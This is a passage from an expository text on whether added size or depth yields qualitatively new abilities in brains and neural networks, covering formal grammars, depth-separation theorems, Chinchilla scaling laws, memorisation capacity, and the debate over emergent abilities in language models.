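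The argument also assumes that the learner has to find the rule from a single exposure. Suppose an animal can hold only one letter in memory at a time but hears ABABAB on many occasions. It can learn that B follows A and that A follows B, which is enough to continue the sequence. The sequence ABBABB is a little harder, because either letter can follow B, but an animal that can hold two letters can learn it in the same way. A small memory may therefore only make such patterns slower to learn.

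Nested patterns are harder, and computer scientists can describe the difference exactly. They call any set of strings a language, and a machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The simplest machine of interest is a finite-state machine, which reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves it from one internal state to another, and its current state is its only memory. The languages that these machines recognise are called regular. The strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on form a regular language, because three states are enough to recognise it: one in which the next letter must be A, one in which it must be B, and one for strings that have already broken the pattern.

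The strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on do not form a regular language. A machine with 100 states can't have a different state for every count from 0 to 100 a's, because there are 101 counts. At least two of them, say 40 and 70, must leave the machine in the same state, so it responds identically to whatever comes next. If it accepts 40 a's followed by 40 b's, it also accepts 70 a's followed by 40 b's, which is not in the language.

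The machine can solve this problem if it has a stack, a pile of symbols where it can reach only the top one. It adds a symbol for every a, removes one for every b, and accepts the string if all the a's come before the b's and the stack empties exactly at the end of the string. Finite-state machines with one stack recognise the context-free languages, which include all the regular languages as well as nested patterns such as matched brackets.

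Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an early theorem about how much memory a machine needs to recognise more than the regular languages. If its working memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of the input, the machine recognises only regular languages, just as a machine with fixed memory does. This threshold is very low, since in base 2 log log n is 4 for an input of 65,536 letters and 5 for an input of about 4.3 billion.

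They also cite the more general space hierarchy theorem. If two memory allowances are reasonably well behaved and one grows faster than the other as inputs get longer, some problem can be solved within the faster-growing allowance but not within the slower-growing one. Many other changes to a computer make no such difference. For example, a second memory tape doesn't enlarge the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve.

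Cantlon and Piantadosi think evolution roughly doubled human capacity, but neither theorem covers a brain that doubles its memory. The theorems concern memory that grows with the input, and a brain doesn't grow when a sentence gets longer. Strictly speaking, every brain, including a mouse's, is a finite-state machine with a huge number of states. When memory is finite, adding more brings gradual gains, which would not by themselves create a sudden gap between a chimpanzee and a human. A 10-bit counter can match up to 1,023 a's with as many b's, and an 11-bit counter can match up to 2,047. If there are two kinds of bracket, the machine must store which kind it opened at each level, so an extra bit allows only one more level of nesting.

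The distinction between classes of language is still useful because it separates having too little memory from lacking a rule. If a system follows a nesting rule but runs out of memory, more memory will let it handle longer strings, which it won't do for a system that has memorised a list of strings. People seem to have the rule, since pencil and paper help them with the sentence about the senator, the chef and the mouse, but nobody has found a way to give an ape the equivalent of pencil and paper.

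### Rodriguez and Granger's theory

If human language needs a stack, proponents of the capacity view have to explain how a brain could acquire one by growing. Rodriguez and Granger (2016) propose an explanation in *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity*. They start from allometry, which gives larger brains more cortex in proportion to the structures beneath it. If evolution added no new circuits, they reason, human abilities probably come from one of the few mechanisms that change in kind as they grow. Formal grammars are one such mechanism, since adding a stack to a machine enlarges the class of patterns it can recognise.

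The proposal builds on an earlier simulation of the loops that connect the cortex with the thalamus. In the model, an input travels from the thalamus to the middle layers of the cortex and then to the upper layers. Cells in the upper layers inhibit their neighbours, so only the group that best matches the input stays active. Similar inputs activate the same group, which therefore acts as a category. The deep layers then send the thalamus a signal that blocks the part of the input this category accounts for, and the cortex categorises what remains. With a picture of a robin, for example, the first cycle might produce "bird" and a later cycle "robin".

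A second loop learns the order of inputs. Deep-layer cells send a more diffuse signal through another part of the thalamus, and it returns as the next input arrives. Cells that receive both the returning signal and the new input strengthen their synapses and come to respond to that particular sequence. The model can therefore form categories, sequences of categories, and categories of those sequences.

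Rodriguez and Granger point out that such a structure is a grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with others. They give this example:

X → AB or A
A → 5 or 23
B → 2A

Starting from X, these rules produce exactly six strings: 5, 23, 525, 5223, 2325 and 23223. Any finite list of strings is a regular language, so recognizing these strings doesn't require a stack. To produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, a grammar needs a rule that refers to itself, such as S → ab or aSb. The simulated loops explain how a brain could build rules, but not how it could nest a rule inside itself without limit.

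After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus sometimes repeat their earlier activity, in the original order or in reverse. Rodriguez and Granger suggest that the cells are adding items to a stack and taking them off again. If so, a cortex that is larger relative to the hippocampus could use the stack more often. It would trigger one stack, hold the result, then trigger another, and so build stacks inside stacks.

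A machine with nested stacks can recognize patterns that a machine with a single stack cannot. Consider the strings abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc. A machine with one stack can match the b's against the a's, but this empties the stack, so it has no count left for the c's. A machine that can store a copy of the whole stack inside another stack can use one copy for the b's and the other for the c's. Human language seems to need more than a single stack too. In Swiss German, several nouns can come before their verbs in the same order as the verbs, whereas a stack returns the last noun first. Stuart Shieber used such sentences in 1985 to show that the language is not context-free. Rodriguez and Granger note that the four best-studied proposals for a grammar of human language all fall within the class that nested stacks can handle.

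The parts of the theory differ a lot in how much evidence they have.

| Step | Status | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops between cortex and thalamus form categories and sequences | Simulated | Recordings should show broad categories first and finer ones in later cycles |
| Later cortical areas build longer rules | Hypothesis that fits recordings made during speech and music | A short but complex pattern should activate later areas more than a long, simple one |
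| The hippocampus works as a stack | Conjecture | Damage to the hippocampus should impair nesting |
| More cortex per unit of hippocampus allows nested stacks | Conjecture | Species with a higher ratio should learn patterns that others cannot |

Existing evidence on the hippocampus is unfavourable. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember the events of a day, but they went to ordinary schools, and their language was within the normal range. The damage was incomplete, so the remaining tissue might have been enough to support these abilities. Reverse replay also has a simpler explanation, since it could help an animal learn which steps led to a reward.

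The ratio of cortex to hippocampus fits the case of Alex, the boy who learned to talk with one hemisphere, better than a count of neurons does. Surgeons who remove or disconnect a hemisphere usually do the same to the hippocampus on that side, so his ratio may hardly have changed. Whales and dolphins fit less well. Their hippocampi are remarkably small for the size of their brains, so their ratio is probably higher than ours, and by the theory they should be able to nest stacks at least as deeply as we can. Rodriguez and Granger mention evidence that whale song may reach the context-free level, but that is less than the theory seems to require. They also don't say what ratio would allow the first nested stack, which makes the theory hard to refute.

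Tests on animals need to check that the animal rejects strings such as aaabb, a control that experimenters have often omitted. An animal that accepts aabb and aaabbb might be accepting any run of a's followed by any run of b's, which a finite-state machine can do. Even with this control, success on short strings shows little, because a large enough finite-state machine can imitate any grammar up to a fixed string length. Rodriguez and Granger accept that experiments can weaken a claim about an animal's computational class but never fully verify it.

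Their theory supports Kurzweil's account of the past but not his forecast. It predicts that human syntax requires a minimum brain size, so reaching that size would bring a real leap in ability. But above it, each further nested stack adds less computational power than the one before, so a much larger cortex would gain comparatively little. They suggest this may help explain why human brains stopped growing and shrank slightly in the last 20,000 to 30,000 years. They also attribute much of what people have achieved, such as advanced mathematics and engineering, to external aids like paper rather than to the unaided brain.

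### What depth adds

The clearest proofs that more of the same parts can do something new concern depth. They use networks whose units output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU. Two of them can produce a function known as the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½), for x between 0 and 1

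The output, T(x), can serve as the input to a second copy of the same two units. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) returns to 0, and the second copy's output rises and falls again. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers, so ten copies, with 20 units in all, give 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces.

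A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, cannot do this with few units. It adds up the outputs of its units, and each unit contributes at most one bend. A line with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows more generally that adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, but feeding one into the other can give k × l.

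Intermediate depths are possible too, because one layer can replace several copies if it is wide enough. The following table shows one way to build the same function at each depth.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

Adding layers to a single-layer network saves an enormous number of units here. Most of the saving comes from the second layer, and going from five layers to ten saves none.

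A wide network also fails if it is limited to 20 units. The ten-layer network, with the same number of units, can correctly label 1,025 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 when the labels alternate between 0 and 1. The output of a single layer of 20 units can switch from one label to the other at most 21 times, so it must get at least 48 percent of the labels wrong. That is at best barely better than guessing, which gets 50 percent wrong. The deep network repeats one module with the same weights each time, so it is made of more of the same part.

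Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a general version. For every whole number k, some function has these two properties:

1. A ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes it exactly.
2. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average.

For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a 20-layer network would need more than a million to match it. For k = 10 the theorem is less impressive, because it only rules out shallow networks of up to 1,024 units and the deep one has 3,012. The bound on the error is also loose, since a network that always answered ½ would be wrong by only 1/4 on average. The theorem matters because of the rate of growth. The number of layers is an exponent in the formula that limits how often a network's output can go up and down, while the number of units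 is only part of the base.

The advantage of depth depends on the function. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes it to repeated composition, so a problem without that structure may gain nothing from depth. The advantage doesn't depend on complicated data, since the tent map takes only a single number as input. Telgarsky also showed that neither deep nor shallow networks can fit most random labellings of a large enough set of points unless they have many more parameters.

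*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) explains that small changes to the weights can also destroy the effect. If every tent is half as high, ten copies in a row still produce a single tent of half height. If every tent is a quarter as high, they produce a single bump with a height of 1/2,048. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses the tent example to argue that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network's size by its weights rather than by its number of units. Each layer has to double the slope, so ten layers produce a slope of 1,024, and on this measure a network that computes a steep function counts as large however its units are arranged.

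The same doubling magnifies errors. An error of 0.0001 in the input can grow to about 0.1 after ten layers. Neurons are noisy, so a cortex is unlikely to compute anything like this function. The principle that later steps can reuse the results of earlier ones might still apply to a cortex.

### Longer inputs and deeper transformers

Work on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, applies the principle to more realistic tasks. A transformer processes all the words or symbols of an input in parallel, and in each layer every position can take in information from others. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) asked how many layers a transformer needs as the input gets longer.

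One of their problems is recognising regular languages. For example, suppose someone shuffles five cups by following a list of n swaps. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can find the final order by following the swaps one at a time. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for lists of every length. A large parallel machine can therefore fail at a task that is easy for a very simple sequential one, because it has too few steps.

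The network doesn't need n steps, because it can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. It then combines the results in the same way, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can recognise any regular language. It can also determine whether two points in a graph of n points are connected, which resembles following a long chain of inferences. Their construction repeats the same block of layers, so adding depth doesn't add parameters.

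They also calculated that a transformer of ordinary size can handle strings of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and up to 440,000 with 80, so every four extra layers double the length. Extra width is a poor substitute for extra layers, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the string length, n. A model can instead write out intermediate steps before it answers, but the number of steps must grow faster than log n.

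Other results also show that adding capacity in parallel has limited benefits. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) examines transformers that receive extra blank symbols as working space. If their depth is fixed, they solve exactly the problems that fixed-depth circuits with a manageable number of threshold units can solve. Repeating the layers more times for longer inputs extends this range, if standard conjectures hold. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the width of such a model makes little difference to which problems it can solve, provided each position has enough memory to store its own address.

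A deep network still needs some width. However deep it is, a ReLU network that is one unit wide can't produce a function that switches between rising and falling, so it can't make a tent. A second unit in each layer removes this limit. Extra width also lets a network store more patterns and handle more of them at once. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. Width can therefore replace depth in principle, but the number of units needed may be impractically large.

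These results further support Kurzweil's later claim about adding levels to the cortex. The loops in the cortex could serve the same purpose as added levels if they reuse tissue the way Merrill and Sabharwal's construction reuses its block of layers, but a chimpanzee's cortex has loops too. Explaining the human advantage by depth would require showing that our cortex can take more useful steps before noise or forgetting spoils the result, and nobody has measured this.

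### Expressivity and learnability

All these theorems are about expressivity, meaning what a system could compute with ideal settings. They don't show that a system would learn those settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about Telgarsky's result, calling it "not an optimization theorem".

In 2019 Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that a deep ReLU network with ordinary random starting weights has, on average, far fewer pieces along a line than it could have. This average grows in proportion to the total number of units, as in a shallow network, and their experiments suggested that training does not change this much. A typical network of ten layers with two units each would therefore have far fewer than 1,024 pieces.

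Training may also fail to find the right weights. It makes small corrections, so a slightly better network needs to have a slightly lower error. With the alternating labels, almost every function that is not very close to the answer has an error of about one half, which leaves little to guide the corrections. Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2019 that, for some problems of this type, training a deep network succeeds only if a shallower one can approximate the answer. They conjectured that this holds in general. If so, the functions for which depth helps most in theory are among those that deep networks are least likely to learn.

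The gap isn't always large. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on regular languages and found that the depth needed in practice closely matched the depth their theory predicts. Training may work here because the swaps can be combined in pairs and a network that handles short lists has already learned part of what it needs for longer ones.

A learner with a larger memory faces a similar difficulty. It can hold more letters and so could use longer rules, but the number of rules it has to search through grows exponentially with their length. In Rodriguez and Granger's theory, a brain builds rules only as complicated as its input requires, so a brain capable of nested stacks would not develop them from simple input. An animal might therefore have the capacity for a pattern but never show it, either because it meets too few examples or because its way of learning does not lead it to the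 rule.

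## How does performance change as an artificial network is enlarged?

The theorems about depth and memory show what a larger network could compute, but not what it learns in practice. To find that out, researchers train many networks of the same design at different sizes and compare the results.

Most of the work uses language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. If a network gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens, since e^2.53 ≈ 12.6.

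### The experiment and its formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed the amount of computation and varied the size of the network. The loss fell and then rose as size increased. Networks that were too small couldn't represent enough of the patterns in the text, while those that were too large used up the computation before they had seen enough text.

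They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the scale of these losses, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

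The formula changed how companies built large models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised anyone with ten times more computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computation.

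The constants they published were less reliable than their advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the constants worse. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

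| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

### A worked example

The following table gives the losses that the 2024 constants predict for a network with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and for larger networks.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
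|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.245 |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.032 | 0.356 | 2.205 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

With the same training text, the first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.197, the next by 0.088 and the one after that by 0.040. Even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 2.173, because enlarging the network doesn't reduce the loss from limited training text. A network with 10 billion parameters and ten times more text has a lower loss than that. It needs no more computation than a network with 100 billion parameters and the original text, because computation depends on the product of parameters and tokens.

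Returns diminish even when network size and training text grow together. Increasing each tenfold takes 100 times the computation and removes 56 percent of the loss above E. Another hundredfold increase in computation, split the same way, would remove 56 percent of what is left. The original constants give nearly the same totals for the first, second and last rows (2.53, 2.34 and 2.11), so the correction matters mainly for choosing the ratio of text to size and for predictions far outside the measured range.

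### What later work changed

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but the ratio was about 20 whichever count they used. However, this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

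The formula itself has a flaw that bears on the question of size. It adds the losses from limited size and limited training, so extra parameters should help equally however much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they help more when there is more text. They therefore raise the sum of the two losses to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

With k = 1 this is the old formula. For the largest held-out runs on their own set of networks, the change cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, but on another team's set the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. If they are right, the table above probably overstates the benefit of enlarging a network trained on a fixed 20 billion tokens.

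When text is very scarce, a larger network can even do worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports experiments in which networks trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. A network with 1.4 billion parameters ended with a higher loss than one with 600 million, even with the number of repetitions tuned for each. The larger network had probably learned too many peculiarities of its small training set. Hoffmann's formula cannot represent this, because in it the loss always falls as N rises.

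Extrapolating these curves is also unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits, depending on the set. The curves are smooth over the measured range, but this is weak support for a forecast about a system thousands of times larger.

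### Why the loss falls smoothly

A network's loss can fall smoothly even if its individual skills do not improve smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network acquires many small skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the nth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+a), the combined frequency of all later skills is roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss from missing skills falls as 1/Nᵃ, which is the size term in the formula.

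For example, if the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a network with the ten most common skills lacks skills whose frequencies add up to about 1/10. With the 100 most common skills, the sum is about 1/100. No single step is visible because each new skill is rarer than the last. This would also allow sudden gains on single tasks while the average loss falls smoothly.

The theory also predicts the exponent for data, which should be a/(1 + a) if a network learns a skill only after the text has called for it often enough. With the 2024 constants, the predicted exponent is 0.26 and the measured one is 0.37. With the original constants, they were 0.25 and 0.28, so correcting the constants made the theory fit worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness, that the theory predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls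 with further training. The direct evidence from language models is also tentative. Michaud and colleagues used a model's gradients, the corrections that training would make, to sort its predictions into skills, and the frequencies of these skills only roughly followed the expected pattern.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation based on width. A network can represent a feature of the text, such as "this is French", as a direction in a space with one dimension for each unit in a layer. If the layer is m units wide, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than m features must therefore let their directions overlap, which is called superposition, and each feature then interferes slightly with the others. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the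 width halves the interference.

In their simple model, this makes the loss fall as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. They found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses matched the prediction. But when there is little overlap, the network represents only the most frequent features, and the loss depends on how common the features it leaves out are, much as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

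The two theories have different consequences for Kurzweil's argument. If a network learns separate skills, each enlargement adds something the smaller network lacked, although the additions become rarer. If superposition dominates, the smaller network already has most of the features, and a larger one merely represents them more cleanly. The evidence from real language models is currently somewhat stronger for superposition. But cleaner features could make a previously useless calculation reliable, and so could still produce a new ability.

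The shape of the curve may depend partly on language rather than on the network. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched experiments on two collections of text. If this holds more widely, a network trained on something other than language could improve at a quite different rate.

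### What a parameter stores

A network's storage capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters, a simpler relationship than the one between size and loss. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers on random data, which contain no patterns to discover, so any prediction better than chance must come from memory. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, and one with 80 billion could store about 36 gigabytes.

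The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the network's design and on what it has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method on another family of transformers and found only about 0.8 bits. In both random-data experiments, the amount stored grew in proportion to the network's size.

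Even 3.6 bits per parameter is far too little to memorise the training text. At a loss of 2.13, each token carries about 3.1 bits that the network could not predict, so 20 tokens per parameter carry about 61 bits. A network trained at that ratio could store roughly 6 percent of this information and has to find general patterns for the rest. Morris and colleagues observed that networks memorised until they were full and only then began to generalise. A general rule therefore does not always come from more storage, which complicates Kurzweil's reply to O'Keefe that adults need more cortex because theirs is full.

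### What added layers do

Trained language models support Kurzweil's later claim about added layers much less than the theorems on depth do. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what followed. Layers in the second half hardly depended on one another and had almost no effect on later tokens, although they mattered for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities instead of producing results for further steps.

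They also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For each pair of layers, they fitted a linear formula that predicts activity in the larger model from activity in the smaller one. Layers matched best when they were at the same relative position, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps, since layers that performed new operations should have been hard to predict. But an average over all activity could miss a new operation that the model uses only occasionally.

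A measurement of loss agrees with this. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the size term of Hoffmann's formula into one part for width and another for depth. The depth part was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. We would expect this if the layers made similar estimates with independent errors, because averaging twice as many estimates halves the mean squared error. The result also fits the one for width. A transformer's parameters grow roughly as its width squared times its depth, so doubling width and depth gives eight times as many parameters and halves both parts of the loss. This corresponds to an exponent of 1/3, close to the 0.348 in the 2024 constants.

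Other studies find more sequential work. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related, which required combining two to ten relationships. In some of the larger models, the answers to easy questions appeared several layers earlier than the answers to hard ones. The effect became clearer after further training on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that removing middle and late layers damages reasoning more than it damages fact retrieval, though the result varied with the model and the scoring method. Language models therefore do some work in steps, but most of their added depth seems to increase precision.

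Large language models can fail at reasoning that takes only two steps. In an experiment from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models read three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. They then had to give a birth year that could be worked out only by combining two of the sentences. Guessing scores 33 percent, and no model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reliably did better. The result shows that a network can have dozens of layers and not learn to use two of them in sequence. However, these models had to answer at once, while today's leading systems are much larger and can write out their reasoning.

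One possible reason is that each layer has its own weights, so a fact that an early layer can look up may be unavailable to a later one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), passing the data through the same layers repeatedly made two-step answers reliable. Csordás and colleagues saw signs that a small model with shared layers used more of its depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof relies on the same kind of repetition, so how a system reuses its parts may matter more than how many levels it has.

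### More steps without more parameters

A language model can also take more steps by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Each token it writes is added to its input, and producing the next token takes another pass through all the layers. A model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens therefore runs through 64,000 layers in sequence, with no added parameters. The model can continue a computation past its last layer only by writing a token and reading it back, so chain of thought is more like working with pencil and paper than having a deeper brain.

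In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length also compute more deeply within each pass. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On competition mathematics, the original 32-billion-parameter model and its retrained version both switched from building up features to refining them at about layer 46 of 64. Hu and colleagues conclude that the better reasoning probably comes from the longer text. They didn't test this by varying the text's length, and they warn that some of their measures of depth are unstable.

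In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues varied how long another model based on Qwen 2.5 32B worked on a problem. When the model was about to stop, they could add "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two problems, with no change to its parameters.

Writing the steps down seems to matter. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that learned to reason in hidden activity instead of words, on arithmetic problems of increasing length. When problems had two or three steps, the intermediate results were visible in its hidden activity. From four steps on, most of them were no longer visible, and the model relied on a partial shortcut.

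## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, with no sign of the threshold that Kurzweil's argument needs. By 2022, however, researchers were reporting that scores on particular tasks jumped at certain model sizes. Others replied that the jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

### What physicists and engineers mean by emergence

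The word "emergence" is older than language models. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could work out in practice from the laws for single particles. One of his examples compares three molecules governed by the same quantum laws. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms and flips to the other side about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule favours neither side. Phosphine is about twice as heavy and flips ten times more slowly. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips on any timescale that matters, so sugar from a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form.

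The change along this series is gradual, because the flipping only slows. Anderson noted that perfectly sharp transitions exist only in the idealised limit of infinitely many particles. Water seems to freeze at an exact temperature because even a glass of it holds around 10²⁵ molecules. So in physics, a property can be emergent without appearing suddenly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, made Anderson's idea measurable. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. They collected cases from published work, many of which used few-shot prompting, where the user puts a few solved examples before a new problem and the model answers without further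 training.

| Task | Model family | Parameters when the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion |
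| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last row is the best case for Kurzweil, because enlarging the existing design was enough where experts had expected to need a new mechanism. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task at any size. Its developers suspected its design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested building a model that reads in both. PaLM, a later Google model, kept the one-directional design and did well once it had 540 billion parameters.

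The size at which models begin to beat guessing on a task can differ between model families. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training text or a better design. Within most families, the larger models were also trained with more computation, so the plots can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

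### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), gave a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the model's accuracy is

accuracy = pᴸ

With ten steps, this gives the following scores.

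| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes that rise look even more sudden, because a model with an accuracy of 0.001 scores exactly zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten, and so seems to have no ability.

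The formula by itself gives a steep curve rather than a jump. For example, if the loss per step halves with each tenfold increase in size, three increases raise whole-answer accuracy from 0.001 to 0.03, then 0.18, then 0.42. The curve looks like a jump only if there are also wide gaps between the sizes tested. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

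They gave these models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The longer answers improved abruptly with model size when they were marked right or wrong, but smoothly when they were scored by how many tokens had to be changed, added or removed to correct them. With many more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers completely right.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. This share is weaker evidence that the measures create the jumps if most of the tests use them anyway. More convincingly, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to reconstruct photographs,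 and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly.

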